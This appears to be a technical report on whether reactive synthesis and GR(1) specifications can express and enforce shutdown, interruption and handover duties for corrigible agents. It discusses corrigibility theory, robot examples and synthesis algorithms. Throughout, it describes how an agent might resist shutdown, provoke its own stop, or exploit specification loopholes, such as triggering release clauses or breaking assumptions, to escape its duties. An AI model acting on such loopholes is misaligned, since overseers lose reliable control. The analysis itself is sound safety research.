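# Can reactive synthesis specify and enforce shutdown and interruption compliance in agents?

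## Reactive synthesis, GR(1) and the duties of a corrigible agent

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a logical specification of how the controller must respond to its inputs over time. Engineers have applied it to hardware circuits, device drivers and robots. The resulting controller meets its specification whatever inputs arrive, and the construction fails only when no such controller exists.

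In AI safety, an agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by its overseers. Much of the research on corrigibility concerns which goals, or which utility function, would leave an agent without a reason to resist shutdown. With reactive synthesis, a designer instead writes "stop when told" as a formula, adds the agent's task and the other duties of a corrigible agent, and runs an algorithm that either returns a controller or establishes that none can exist. How well this approach works depends first on whether the duties can be expressed in a logic that synthesis tools can handle.

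### The synthesis game

The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957. It concerns reactive systems, which never terminate. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* contrasts them with programs that read input, compute and terminate. At each step, a reactive system receives values for its input variables and must choose values for its output variables, knowing only the inputs so far. A specification defines which infinite sequences of inputs and outputs are acceptable. Church's problem is to find a system that produces only acceptable sequences, whatever inputs it receives.

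Julius Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the synthesis problem in 1969 by treating it as a game. In each round the environment picks the inputs, then the system picks the outputs. Play goes on forever, and the system wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the specification. Büchi and Landweber showed that an algorithm can decide which side has a winning strategy, and that a winning system needs only finite memory. The controller is therefore a finite-state machine, with a finite set of states, a rule for moving between them as inputs arrive, and a rule for choosing outputs.

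"Environment" here means everything that sets the controller's inputs, including sensor readings, faults, other machines and the human operator who can press the stop button. The game treats all of these as one opponent, so the controller's guarantee can't depend on the operator's cooperation except where the specification explicitly assumes it. This doesn't imply that the operator is hostile.

Synthesis guarantees only that any controller it returns meets the specification, as an example from Finkbeiner shows. Two clients share a communication bus, and an arbiter must eventually grant every request without ever granting both at once. One correct controller has five states and answers requests as they come in. A simpler one ignores the requests and alternates between the two clients forever. Both meet the specification, and synthesis may return either. If a specification permits a controller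 that ignores its users, the algorithm is working correctly when it returns one.

The usual language for such specifications is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for describing programs. An LTL formula describes a single run, step by step. *Tutorial*, a set of seminar slides by Finkbeiner, gives two requirements for a coffee machine: pressing start makes it brew for two cycles and then produce coffee, and pressing power-off ends the brewing immediately and permanently. In LTL, they are written roughly as follows.

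```
G (start → (X brew ∧ X X brew ∧ F coffee))
G (off → X G ¬brew)
```

G means "at this step and every later one", F means "at this step or some later one", and X means "at the next step". The upper line means that whenever someone presses start, the machine brews for the next two steps and coffee appears at some point. (Requiring the coffee to come after the brewing would take a few more X's.) The lower line means that whenever someone presses off, the machine never brews from the next step onwards.

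A specification is realizable if some controller satisfies it against every permitted behaviour of the environment. Each of the two lines is realizable alone. A machine that brews and pours at every step satisfies the upper line, and one that never brews satisfies the lower. Together the lines are unrealizable, as the slides point out, because someone can press both buttons in the same step, and the machine must then both brew and not brew. Spacing out the presses does not help, since off is permanent and any later press of start requires brewing again.

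The two lines are consistent, however, because both hold on a run where nobody presses either button. Realizability is a stronger requirement than consistency, since the system must satisfy the specification whatever its environment does. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) recalls that two early attempts to synthesize programs from temporal logic checked only whether some satisfying run existed, and so ignored the possibility of an adversarial environment. A stop command needs the stronger requirement, because a specification that works only as long as nobody presses the button is useless.

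### The GR(1) form

Synthesis from unrestricted LTL takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so practical tools often use fragments of the logic, as *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) notes. The relevant fragment here is GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1), for which synthesis takes time polynomial in the size of the game. A GR(1) specification is divided into assumptions, which state what the designer assumes about the environment, and guarantees, which state what the controller must do if the assumptions hold. Assumptions and guarantees each include three kinds of condition.

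| Kind | Assumption about the environment | Guarantee by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | θe, on the first inputs | θs, on the first inputs and outputs |
| Safety | G ρe, on which inputs may come next, given the current state | G ρs, on which outputs may answer them |
| Infinitely often | GF Je, for one or more conditions Je | GF Js, for one or more conditions Js |

GF combines two earlier operators. GF J means that at every step, there is a later step at which J holds; in other words, J holds infinitely often.

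The rows of the table reflect the standard distinction between safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. For example, once the lift has moved with its doors open, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite part of a run can refute it because the good thing may still happen later. GR(1) expresses liveness through its infinitely-often conditions.

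Bloem and colleagues illustrate the form with a realizable specification for a lift controller. The environment controls a call button on each floor, and the controller controls the lift's position. The assumptions are that no button is on at the start, that a call stays on until the lift arrives, and that it then goes off. The guarantees are that the lift starts on the first floor, is in one place at a time, moves at most one floor per step, and does not go up unless somebody has called it. Each floor also has a liveness guarantee that, infinitely often, either nobody is calling from that floor or the lift is there. This guarantee is fairly weak on its own, because it could hold even if calls went off before the lift arrived. Combined with the assumption that calls persist, it ensures that every call is served, so that result depends on how the people pressing the buttons behave.

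The natural phrasing of "every request eventually receives an answer", G(request → F answer), is outside the syntax of GR(1), but the requirement can be expressed with an auxiliary variable that tracks open requests. In *Spectra*, which presents a specification language and tool set built on GR(1), Maoz and Ringert (2019) report that the fragment covers most of a well-known catalogue of specification patterns. Some liveness conditions still cannot be expressed, and Bloem and colleagues name reactivity conditions of the kind "if P holds infinitely often, so does Q", which a designer cannot in general impose as guarantees.

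### What the controller owes when an assumption fails

Bloem and colleagues use a two-variable example to show a defect in the natural reading of a GR(1) specification as a single implication, in which all the guarantees hold if all the assumptions hold. The environment sets x and the controller sets y. The assumptions are that x stays on and that x and y are equal infinitely often. The guarantees are that y always equals x and that y is off infinitely often.

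Under the plain implication, a controller can satisfy the specification by always setting y to the opposite of x. This breaks its own safety guarantee at every step, but x and y are then never equal, so an assumption fails and the implication still holds.

Strict semantics, the reading that GR(1) tools commonly adopt, closes this route. It replaces the single implication with three, joined by "and":

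```
θe → θs
θe → G ((H ρe) → ρs)
(θe ∧ G ρe) → ((GF Je1 ∧ … ∧ GF Jem) → (GF Js1 ∧ … ∧ GF Jsn))
```

The new operator H looks backwards and means "at every step so far". The middle line therefore requires the controller to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions, whether or not the liveness assumptions hold. In the example, y must now stay on as long as x does. x and y are then always equal, so the liveness assumption holds, but y is never off. The specification is therefore unrealizable, which shows the designer that the original could be satisfied only by cheating.

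The order of violations also matters. In another of their examples, the environment and the controller must each keep increasing a number, but the environment's number is capped at ten and the controller's at five, so both must eventually fail. The controller wins under the plain implication because the environment is bound to fail too. Under strict semantics it loses because it fails first, and the environment's later failure does not excuse it.

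Strict semantics is the right reading for shutdown. "Halt when the stop command arrives" is most naturally a safety guarantee, so under strict semantics it binds from the first step and still holds if a liveness assumption fails, such as the assumption that the operator will eventually release the stop. But once the environment has broken a safety assumption, even once, H ρe is false for the rest of the run and the middle line imposes no further requirement. In the controller that Bloem and colleagues construct, the output at the moment of such a breach is arbitrary. If a designer assumes, for convenience, that the operator never presses stop and start together, the proof no longer guarantees anything, including the halt, from the first time the operator does so. Safety assumptions about the operator are therefore the riskiest in the specification, and a designer who cares about the stop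 command should make very few of them.

### Three accounts of what a corrigible agent must do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion with an argument about incentives. An agent that maximizes almost any utility function will score higher if it keeps running with that function intact, so by default it has a reason to resist both shutdown and correction. They call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four desiderata:

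1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when these break, or at least to notify the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

They then turn to a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and list separate requirements for its utility function. Two of these go beyond the list above. The function must give the agent no incentive to cause the button to be pressed, and the agent should pursue its normal goal as long as nobody presses it. The first requirement is there because an agent might find shutdown too attractive, rather than resist it, and do deliberate harm to make its programmers press the button. They examine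 several candidate functions, but none meets every requirement.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, states the smaller problem as three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, it does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley acknowledges that these conditions do not cover repair of the button, openness to modification or the conduct of subagents. The smaller problem is more precise and lends itself to theorems. Thornley's theorems suggest that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few harmless-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, either to stop people from pressing it or to get them to press it.

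Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, keeps the three-part structure but makes three changes. First, the duties apply only in specified circumstances C, because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different situations. Second, a shutdown request in any form replaces the button. Third, the agent is allowed to cause such requests, because it is good for an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe to encourage its own shutdown. Thorstad is most interested in the version where C is the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe, because arguments for existential risk depend on that version. The paper contends that those arguments still lack substantial assumptions and evidence.

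Some of these differences matter more than others when the duty is written as a formula. Whether the agent is shut down by a button or a request makes no difference, since either is an input variable. Restricting the duty to circumstances C matters a great deal, because a controller can act only on what it observes. A duty to halt "when C holds" needs an input that tracks C, and no sensor detects that an existential catastrophe is coming. An unconditional duty to halt on every shutdown command is easier to write and also stronger, since it includes the commands given when C holds.

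The disagreement over causing a shutdown is harder to settle. A robot that reports a fault in its own brakes will probably be told to stop. On a strict reading of Thornley's condition, it comes close to a violation, though this depends heavily on what "try" means. Under Thorstad's condition, it has behaved well. The desiderata of Soares and colleagues forbid deceiving the programmers, which the robot could hardly avoid if it kept quiet. Any formula for this duty has to distinguish provoking a stop from giving the operator an honest reason for one.

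### Five duties, three questions

Together the three accounts yield five duties.

1. **Halt on command.** All three accounts contain this. It is the stop duty, the guarantee that the agent halts when someone gives the stop command.
2. **Keep the command usable, and repair it.** This comes from the third and fourth desiderata of Soares and colleagues, and it extends to any subagents.
3. **Do not cause or prevent the command.** Thornley includes both halves, Thorstad only the ban on preventing.
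4. **Report truthfully.** This is the part of the ban on manipulation and deception that concerns what the agent tells its operator.
5. **Otherwise do the task.** Without it the stop duty is trivial, because a controller that halts at the first step and never moves again satisfies it perfectly.

Maoz and Ringert have already written the stop duty by itself in GR(1). Their example specification, for a forklift robot built from Lego, includes a guarantee that the robot stops while the emergency-off switch is on. No published work seems to write the duties out together in GR(1), so the mapping from duties to formulas is this report's own. The nearest formal treatments use other methods. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm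 to the user. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses utility functions in a game where an assistant may act, wait for a human or switch itself off. It counts the off switch as functional exactly when waiting, followed by a human "off", leads to a shutdown state. That definition concerns what would happen if the human gave the order, even if the human never does.

For each duty, we ask whether GR(1) can express it, whether a controller for it exists, and whether the result holds on a running agent.

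Expressing a duty requires both a formula and a model in which the agent could violate it. Thornley gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, as an example of an agent that people can easily shut down because it has no way to interfere. The same is true of a synthesized controller whose model treats the stop command as a free input. None of its outputs can affect the command, so it trivially satisfies the ban on preventing it. The ban constrains the controller only if the designer adds outputs that can block, degrade or provoke the command. Even then, LTL describes single runs, while some of the duties concern what the operator could have done, or would have done had the agent behaved differently.

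Whether a controller exists depends on all the formulas together, as the coffee machine shows. Soares and colleagues also raise an objection to safety by added penalties that bears on synthesis. They argue that penalizing deception makes the agent search for exotic ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of deception doesn't cover, and that nobody should build a system that runs such a search, even if they expect the search to fail. A synthesis algorithm runs a similar search for any strategy that satisfies the formulas, with no bias towards the one the designer had in mind. But this search ends before the controller is switched on, so the designer can examine the result and amend the specification. The objection still applies, but to the quality of the formulas and of the inspection rather than to the running agent.

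Whether the running agent behaves as intended depends partly on things the proof does not cover. The forklift's guarantee ties its motor commands to an input variable. One piece of software sets that variable from the physical switch, and others pass the commands to the motors. The proof covers only the controller between them, and it establishes only the guarantees listed in the specification. One synthesized controller commanded the robot to lift cargo when it had already lifted cargo, which the specification did not forbid, and this destroyed the lifting mechanism. Maoz and Ringert then added a guarantee against it.

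Agents built on large language models are not produced by a synthesis algorithm, so any guarantee must come from an external component that monitors them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports monitors that check LTL rules while such an agent runs, taking milliseconds per rule. It lists translating requirements into formal rules among the open problems.

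## Writing "stop when told" as a formula

*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) describes a robot forklift with two wheel motors, a motor for the fork, a sensor that detects stations, two distance sensors and an emergency-off button. The robot has to keep carrying cargo between stations without running into anything. It also has to stop moving if somebody presses the button, a requirement that takes up one line of the specification.

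```
G (emgOff → (stopping ∧ lift = NIL))
GF (lift = DROP ∨ emgOff ∨ lowObstacle)
```

### The stop duty, symbol by symbol

In the upper line, the input emgOff is true while the button is down. "Stopping" is shorthand for both wheel motors receiving the command STOP, and lift = NIL means that the fork's motor receives no command. The formula contains no X, so the robot must respond in the same step that the controller reads the button. It can do so because the environment moves first in each round.

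The formula doesn't fix how long a step lasts. Maoz and Ringert ran the robot in two ways. In one version, the controller waits two seconds after each cycle of reading the sensors, choosing outputs and driving the motors, so that every movement has time to finish. In the other, it runs continuously, at about 50 milliseconds per cycle. The same formula therefore requires a response within roughly two seconds in the slow version and 50 milliseconds in the fast one. In the slow version, a button tap that begins and ends between two readings has no effect unless the button's software stores it.

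A less obvious problem is that the fork can keep moving after a stop. In the continuous version, a further guarantee requires lift = NIL while the fork is still carrying out an earlier command. NIL therefore means "no new command", not "hold still". If somebody presses the button while the fork is rising, the controller satisfies the stop duty by sending NIL, and the fork keeps rising unless the motor's own software intervenes. A stop duty covers only the outputs it lists, and its effect depends on what those outputs mean to the hardware. The forklift has three outputs, but an agent that can also send messages or start other programs needs a stop duty that lists those actions too.

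### Excusing a stopped robot from its task

The lower line requires that at least one of three things holds infinitely often: the controller commands the fork to drop cargo, the emergency-off button is down, or the robot faces a low obstacle away from any station. If the line were only GF (lift = DROP), no controller could satisfy both lines when an operator pressed the button and never let go, because the stop duty would hold the fork's command at NIL forever. Adding emgOff removes this conflict. Maoz and Ringert explain that emgOff and lowObstacle "liberate the forklift from its obligation" if they occur infinitely often.

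Leaving the obstacle aside, one can rewrite the guarantee to show exactly how much it excuses.

```
GF (drop ∨ emgOff)   is equivalent to   (FG ¬emgOff) → GF drop
```

FG means "from some step onwards, always", so the robot must keep making deliveries forever only if the operator eventually stops pressing the button for good. If the operator presses it briefly once a day forever, the robot can satisfy the guarantee without making a single delivery. The controller cannot predict whether another press is coming, so after each one it must head for a delivery as if that press were the last, but it can start afresh each time.

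The obstacle clause is looser, because a robot that waits in front of a low obstacle satisfies the guarantee for as long as the obstacle stays there, even if it could easily drive around it. The robot can also trigger this clause itself by driving up to an obstacle, whereas it cannot influence the button, at least in the model. Under a release clause, being stopped counts as success, which is harmless only while the agent cannot get itself stopped.

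The designer could instead keep GF drop as the guarantee and add the assumption GF ¬emgOff, which says that the operator always eventually releases the emergency stop. The two approaches place different requirements on the robot depending on how the operator behaves.

| What the operator does | With the release clause | With the assumption GF ¬emgOff |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually leaves the button alone | Endless deliveries | Endless deliveries |
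| Keeps pressing and letting go | No deliveries | Endless deliveries |
| Presses and never lets go | No deliveries, but every other guarantee | No liveness guarantee of any kind |

The bottom row is a permanent shutdown, which makes the assumption false. Under strict semantics, the robot must still stop, but the failed assumption cancels every liveness guarantee, including those a stopped robot could easily keep, such as sending its position infinitely often. The release clause excuses the robot only from the guarantee that contains the clause. It is the better choice for a corrigible agent because the alternative builds the controller on the assumption that no shutdown is permanent.

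The assumption also makes the middle row harder to satisfy, possibly too hard for any controller. The forklift's specification assumes that a loaded robot driving forward will eventually find a free station unless it stops or backs up. An operator who presses the button at every second step still releases it infinitely often, but the robot stops at each press, so the specification no longer guarantees that it will find a free station.

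Safety guarantees that require the robot to act need release clauses too. Maoz and Ringert (2018), in *On the Software Engineering Challenges of Applying Reactive Synthesis to Robotics*, consider adding the rule that the forklift goes forward whenever it faces no low obstacle, G (¬lowObstacle → forwarding). This rule conflicts with the stop duty and makes the specification unrealizable, because somebody may press the button when there is no low obstacle. Adding ¬emgOff to the condition removes the conflict. They also report that adding the one-line stop duty to an earlier version of the forklift affected the controller's behaviour in almost all of its states. A designer who adds a stop duty late therefore has to reread every guarantee that requires movement.

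### Six versions of an interruption

GR(1) can express each of the following meanings of "stop when told". Here stop, reset and takeover are inputs, halt abbreviates the outputs that count as standing still, and yield means that the agent's commands no longer reach the motors.

| Version | Main guarantee | What it also permits |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | G (stop → halt) | Moving again as soon as the command ends |
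| Stop within k steps | G (n = k → halt) | Any behaviour before the deadline, and moving again after one halted step |
| Stop eventually | GF ¬pending | Any finite delay |
| Stay stopped until reset | G ((stop ∨ latched) → halt) | Moving straight after the reset, without a start command |
| Pause and resume | G (stop → (halt ∧ (X phase) = phase)) | Resuming on outdated information |
| Hand over to a human | G (takeover → yield) | Leaving the human with a situation that is already lost |

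The forklift uses the first version. Several of the others depend on the past, which GR(1) handles through memory variables. The forklift already has one, spec_loaded, which becomes true after the fork lifts, becomes false after it drops, and otherwise keeps its value. The formulas must fully determine the next value of each memory variable. Otherwise the synthesis algorithm could choose the value itself and, for example, never record that a stop command is pending. The variables in the table start at zero or false and follow these rules at every step.

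```
X n       = n + 1 if ¬halt ∧ (stop ∨ n > 0), and 0 otherwise   (k ≥ 1)
X pending ↔ ((pending ∨ stop) ∧ ¬halt)
X latched ↔ (stop ∨ (latched ∧ ¬reset))
```

The variable n counts the steps since the oldest stop command that the agent has not yet answered. When n reaches k, the agent must halt. A designer has to choose k based on the length of a step, since ten steps take twenty seconds on the slow forklift and half a second on the fast one. With the deadline alone, if the operator keeps the button down, the agent may halt for one step, run for k steps, and repeat. A second guarantee prevents this by keeping a halted agent halted while the command lasts: G ((halt ∧ stop ∧ X stop) → X halt).

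"Stop eventually" means G (stop → F halt), an instance of the response pattern. In *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns*, Maoz and Ringert automatically translate this pattern into GR(1), along with most others in a well-known catalogue (52 of 55 in total). They turn each pattern into a deterministic automaton that reads the run and accepts it if certain states recur infinitely often. They then store the automaton's current state in memory variables and add a GF condition for the accepting states. Each use of a pattern needs at most three extra variables, and the response pattern needs only one, pending.

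"Stop eventually" is easy to write but too weak. A robot that has carried on for a year after the stop command has not yet violated the guarantee, and no monitor could ever report a violation. Adding the assumption that the operator always lets go of the button makes the problem worse, although each formula looks reasonable by itself. "Stop eventually" is a liveness guarantee, so it lapses when that assumption fails. An operator who holds the button down until the robot stops breaks the assumption, and the robot then never has to stop.

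The response pattern suits assumptions better than it suits stop commands, because a person giving a stop command usually needs a deadline. Five of the seven assumptions in the slow forklift's specification use the pattern, since a designer often knows that a movement will eventually change the sensor readings but not how many steps that will take.

If the robot must stay stopped until reset, a brief tap causes a lasting stop. The tap makes the input stop true at only one step, so the release clause GF (drop ∨ stop) would still require deliveries from a robot that must not move, and no controller could comply if nobody ever pressed reset. The clause therefore has to refer to the memory variable, as in GF (drop ∨ latched). The coffee machine's permanent power-off is the special case in which no reset exists.

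For pause and resume, the designer needs a variable such as phase, which records the task's progress and keeps its value during the stop. The forklift's spec_loaded behaves this way in the slow version, because its value doesn't change while lift = NIL. That works if the robot still has its cargo when it resumes, but the variable is wrong if a person has taken the cargo off the fork during the stop, which is a fairly likely reason for stopping a forklift.

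### Stop categories in machinery standards

Machine builders make similar distinctions without temporal logic. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, summarized in a manual from the motor maker JVL. In category 0, the machine stops because its motors immediately lose power. In category 1, the control system brings the machine to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off. In category 2, the stop is also controlled but the power stays on, according to the robot maker Universal Robots' page *Stop Categories*.

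Category 0 resembles "stop at once", except that the motors have no power, so the controller's commands make no difference. Category 1 is closer to "stop within k steps" followed by a power cut, and it relies on the controller only until the cut. The forklift's stop duty is closest to category 2, because the controller sends STOP and NIL at every step and nothing in the specification removes the power. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary entry, engineers may use categories 0 and 1, but not category 2, to shut a machine down in the event of danger. Under these rules, a stop that exists only as a guarantee on a controller's outputs is therefore not acceptable for emergencies, even if the proof is sound.

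The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) requires a particular combination of the versions above. The stop control must have priority over the start controls. An emergency stop command must remain in force after the person lets go of the device, until somebody specifically overrides it. Releasing the device must only permit a restart, not cause one. "Stay stopped until reset" meets most of these requirements but lets the machine move straight after the reset. To prevent this, the designer can replace `latched` with a three-valued variable, `mode`. A stop command sets `mode` to `stopped` from any state, reset changes `stopped` to `ready`, and start changes `ready` to `running`. If stop arrives together with another command, stop takes effect.

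```
G ((stop ∨ mode ≠ running) → halt)
```

The Regulation also requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". LTL cannot directly express "as quickly as possible", because it compares one controller with all the others. The designer can approximate it by trying deadlines k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the specification is realizable. None of the stop categories corresponds to "stop eventually".

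For control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy, the Regulation also requires that it be possible at all times to correct the machine to maintain its safety. This comes close to making corrigibility a legal duty. The requirement is harder to formalize than a halt because it concerns what people can do as well as what the machine does.

### Warning the driver in time

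Handing over control differs from halting because the person who takes over must be ready. In *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, Li, Sadigh and colleagues study cars that drive themselves most of the time and occasionally need their driver. Their design has an automatic controller, a human driver, and an advisory controller that tells the driver when to take over. The driver can also take over at any time without being told, for instance by pressing the brake, and the driver's commands then replace the automatic controller's.

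They set four criteria for such a system. The advisory controller must base its warnings on what has happened so far, not on predictions. It should call on the driver as little as possible, taking into account the probability of failure and the effort required of the driver. Each warning must come at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is the driver's response time. The automatic controller must keep the car safe until the warning and for T − 1 steps after it. They cite driver reaction times of between 1 and 2.5 seconds. With steps as short as the fast forklift's, T would have to be between 20 and 50.

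Their algorithm starts from a GR(1) specification that no controller can meet. Every such specification has a counterstrategy, a way for the environment to defeat any controller. The algorithm represents the counterstrategy as a graph and finds the set of environment moves with the lowest total weight to rule out, early enough to give the driver T steps before any failure. It then synthesizes an automatic controller that assumes the environment will not make these moves. While the car drives, a monitor checks this assumption and warns the driver as soon as the environment violates it. In one example, car A has to keep car B in sight while car C may pull in and block the view. With T = 1, the tool returns three conditions on how the other two cars move next.

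This handles the problem in the last row of the table of versions, where an agent could hand over control when it is already too late to recover. It doesn't ensure that anybody responds, and the guarantee ends after T steps even if the driver is asleep.

A two-variable example in the same paper shows what can go wrong when an algorithm repairs a stop duty. The specification assumes GF ¬x and guarantees G (¬x → ¬y) and GF y. Li and colleagues use it only to illustrate their method, but if x means "permission to run" and y means "running", it combines a stop duty with a task that has no release clause. It is unrealizable because the environment can withhold permission forever. To make it realizable, they derive an assumption that amounts to x being on at every step after the first, which means that nobody ever gives the stop command again. This contradicts the original assumption that x goes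 off infinitely often. The task needed a release clause, but the repair ruled out the stop command instead. A designer should check whether any assumption that a tool proposes does the same.

### Who prevails

Li and colleagues consider it unsafe to let an automatic controller override human input, especially because the environment is hard to model fully. Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, allow such overrides because operators make mistakes. They divide a mobile robot's LTL task into hard constraints, such as avoiding obstacles, and soft ones, such as patrolling certain places. The robot plans its route by graph search, not by solving a game against its operator, and uses a simple rule to combine its own steering with the operator's.

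```
u = u_r + κ · u_h
```

Here u is the robot's velocity, u_r is the velocity from its own controller, and u_h is the operator's input. The factor κ depends on the distance to the nearest region from which the robot could no longer satisfy its hard constraints. It is zero within a chosen safety distance of such a region and rises smoothly to one over a small buffer beyond it. The operator therefore has full influence in open space and none near a forbidden region. Guo and colleagues prove, under a condition on the robot's own controller, that the robot stays out of these regions whatever the operator does. The soft constraints are more flexible. The robot estimates how much weight the operator puts on them from the operator's steering and adjusts its plan.

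The rule works well for an operator who steers towards a wall by mistake, but badly for one who wants the robot to halt. To hold the robot still, the operator has to cancel u_r with an opposite input, which has no effect where κ is zero. One of the paper's example hard constraints requires the robot to visit the charging station infinitely often, which a permanently stopped robot cannot do. A stop command would therefore have to be a hard constraint, and the charging rule would need an exception for when the robot is told to stop.

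Machinery standards give the stop function precedence, with few exceptions. An early edition of ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, requires the stop function to override all others in every operating mode, but without impairing any means of releasing trapped people (ISO, 1996). A later edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), keeps the override and requires that a single human action can trigger the stop.

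GR(1) does not rank guarantees. All of them must hold, so precedence depends on which formula contains the exception. Suppose a mobile robot has to cross a railway line and must never stand still on the tracks. The input `danger` is true while the robot is on the tracks. The designer can write the duty to stop in two ways.

```
G (stop → halt)
G ((stop ∧ ¬danger) → halt)
```

The upper formula gives the stop command priority, so the rule about the tracks needs a release clause. The lower one gives priority to the rule about the tracks. If the designer writes no exception in either place, the specification is unrealizable whenever somebody can press stop while the robot is crossing. The designer then learns of the conflict before the robot moves.

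The lower formula leaves a loophole because the robot's own movements determine whether danger is true. A robot that drives back and forth on the crossing never has to halt. Adding the deadline G (n = k → halt) closes the loophole by giving the robot k steps to clear the tracks and stop. If the robot must also never stand still on the tracks, a controller exists only if the robot can always clear them within k steps.

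## How a GR(1) tool finds a controller, and what it costs

A GR(1) tool calculates whether a robot can always clear a railway crossing within k steps. It finds the winning states, which are the states of the game from which the controller can win. A state is one combination of values for all the variables, including the memory variables. The specification is realizable if, for every permitted first input, the controller has a first output that puts the game in a winning state. Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar published the algorithm in 2006, and Bloem and colleagues describe it in full.

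### Three ways for a state to qualify

The basic operation, Pre(S), takes a set of states S and returns the states from which the controller can make sure that the next state is in S. Because the environment moves first, the controller needs a suitable output for every input the environment might choose.

The algorithm applies this operation inside three nested loops, which compute the sets Win, Near and Stay.

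```
ν Win. ⋂j  μ Near. ⋃i  ν Stay.
    (Js(j) ∩ Pre(Win))  ∪  Pre(Near)  ∪  (¬Je(i) ∩ Pre(Stay))
```

Js(j) contains the states that meet the j-th infinitely-often guarantee, or goal. ¬Je(i) contains the states where the condition of the i-th infinitely-often assumption is false. The symbols ν and μ mark two ways to compute a set. For ν, the tool starts with all states and removes those that fail the test. For μ, it starts with no states and adds those that pass. In both cases, it repeats the step until the set stops changing.

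The lower line gives a state three ways to qualify:

- It meets the current goal, and the controller can move to a state in Win, from which it can pursue the next goal.
- The controller can move closer to the goal, to a state that is already in Near.
- An assumption's condition is false there, and the controller can move to a state in Stay.

Near starts empty and grows because the controller must reach its goal in finitely many steps. If Near started with all states and shrank, a controller that postponed the goal forever would be accepted. Win and Stay can start with all states because they describe behavior that may continue forever. The controller must keep meeting its goals, but it may instead wait forever in states where the same assumption's condition is false. That assumption then fails, so the controller no longer has to meet the liveness guarantees. A controller can exploit this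 by causing the failure itself, because the formula doesn't distinguish failures by who caused them.

### The stop game by hand

The smallest game with a stop duty has one input, stop, and one output, work. The rule G (stop → ¬work) excludes one of the four combinations of values, which leaves three legal states:

- **working**: stop is off and work is on.
- **idle**: both are off.
- **stopped**: stop is on and work is off.

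The same moves are available in every state. If the operator presses stop, the next state is stopped. Otherwise the controller chooses between working and idle. Pre(S) therefore contains all three states if S includes stopped and at least one of working and idle, and is empty if it doesn't.

If the goal is GF work and we assume nothing about the operator, no state can qualify in the third way, so the Stay loop has no effect.

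```
pass 1   Win  = {working, idle, stopped}
         Near = ∅, then {working}, then no change
pass 2   Win  = {working}
         Near = ∅, then no change
end      Win  = ∅
```

In pass 1, working stays in Win because it meets the goal. The other two states don't, because the controller cannot force the game into working while the operator can press stop. In pass 2, working leaves Win too, because the operator can move the game from there to stopped, which is no longer in Win. The winning region is therefore empty, and the operator's winning strategy is to hold stop forever.

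With a release clause, the goal becomes GF (work ∨ stop), which both working and stopped meet.

```
pass 1   Win  = {working, idle, stopped}
         Near = ∅, then {working, stopped}, then {working, idle, stopped}
end      Win  = {working, idle, stopped}
```

The tool adds idle to Near because the controller can ensure that the next state is in {working, stopped} whatever the operator does. If the operator presses stop, the game moves to stopped. Otherwise, the controller moves it to working. Every state is winning after a single pass.

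The designer could instead keep the goal GF work and assume GF ¬stop. The condition ¬stop is false in the state stopped, so that state can now qualify in the third way.

```
pass 1   Win  = {working, idle, stopped}
         Near = ∅
             Stay = {working, idle, stopped}, then {working, stopped}, then no change
         Near = {working, stopped}
             Stay = {working, idle, stopped}, then no change
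         Near = {working, idle, stopped}
end      Win  = {working, idle, stopped}
```

Again, every state is winning. Stopped remains in Stay because the controller can wait there while the operator holds the button and start working when the operator releases it.

### From winning states to a controller

The tool saves the intermediate values of Near and Stay because Win alone isn't enough to determine how the controller can make progress. In Bloem and colleagues' construction, the controller has one strategy for each goal and a counter that records the current goal. When the controller is in a state that meets this goal, it may move to any winning state and switch to the next goal. Otherwise, it moves to a state in an earlier value of Near if it can, and remains in Stay if it can't.

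In the stop game, the release clause and the assumption give the same winning region but permit different moves. The table shows which moves the controller may make next if the operator is not pressing stop.

| Current state | With GF (work ∨ stop) | With GF work, assuming GF ¬stop |
|---|---|---|
| working | work or idle | work or idle |
| idle | work | work |
| stopped | work or idle | work |

As with the forklift's deliveries, an operator who keeps pressing and letting go can leave the task undone under the release clause but not under the assumption, and the bottom row shows why. The two specifications have identical winning regions, so a tool that reports only "realizable" doesn't show this difference.

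### The price of a variable

Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from unrestricted LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The standard method translates the formula into an automaton and then makes the automaton deterministic, and each step can cause an exponential increase in size. GR(1) avoids both steps because the game can use its conditions directly.

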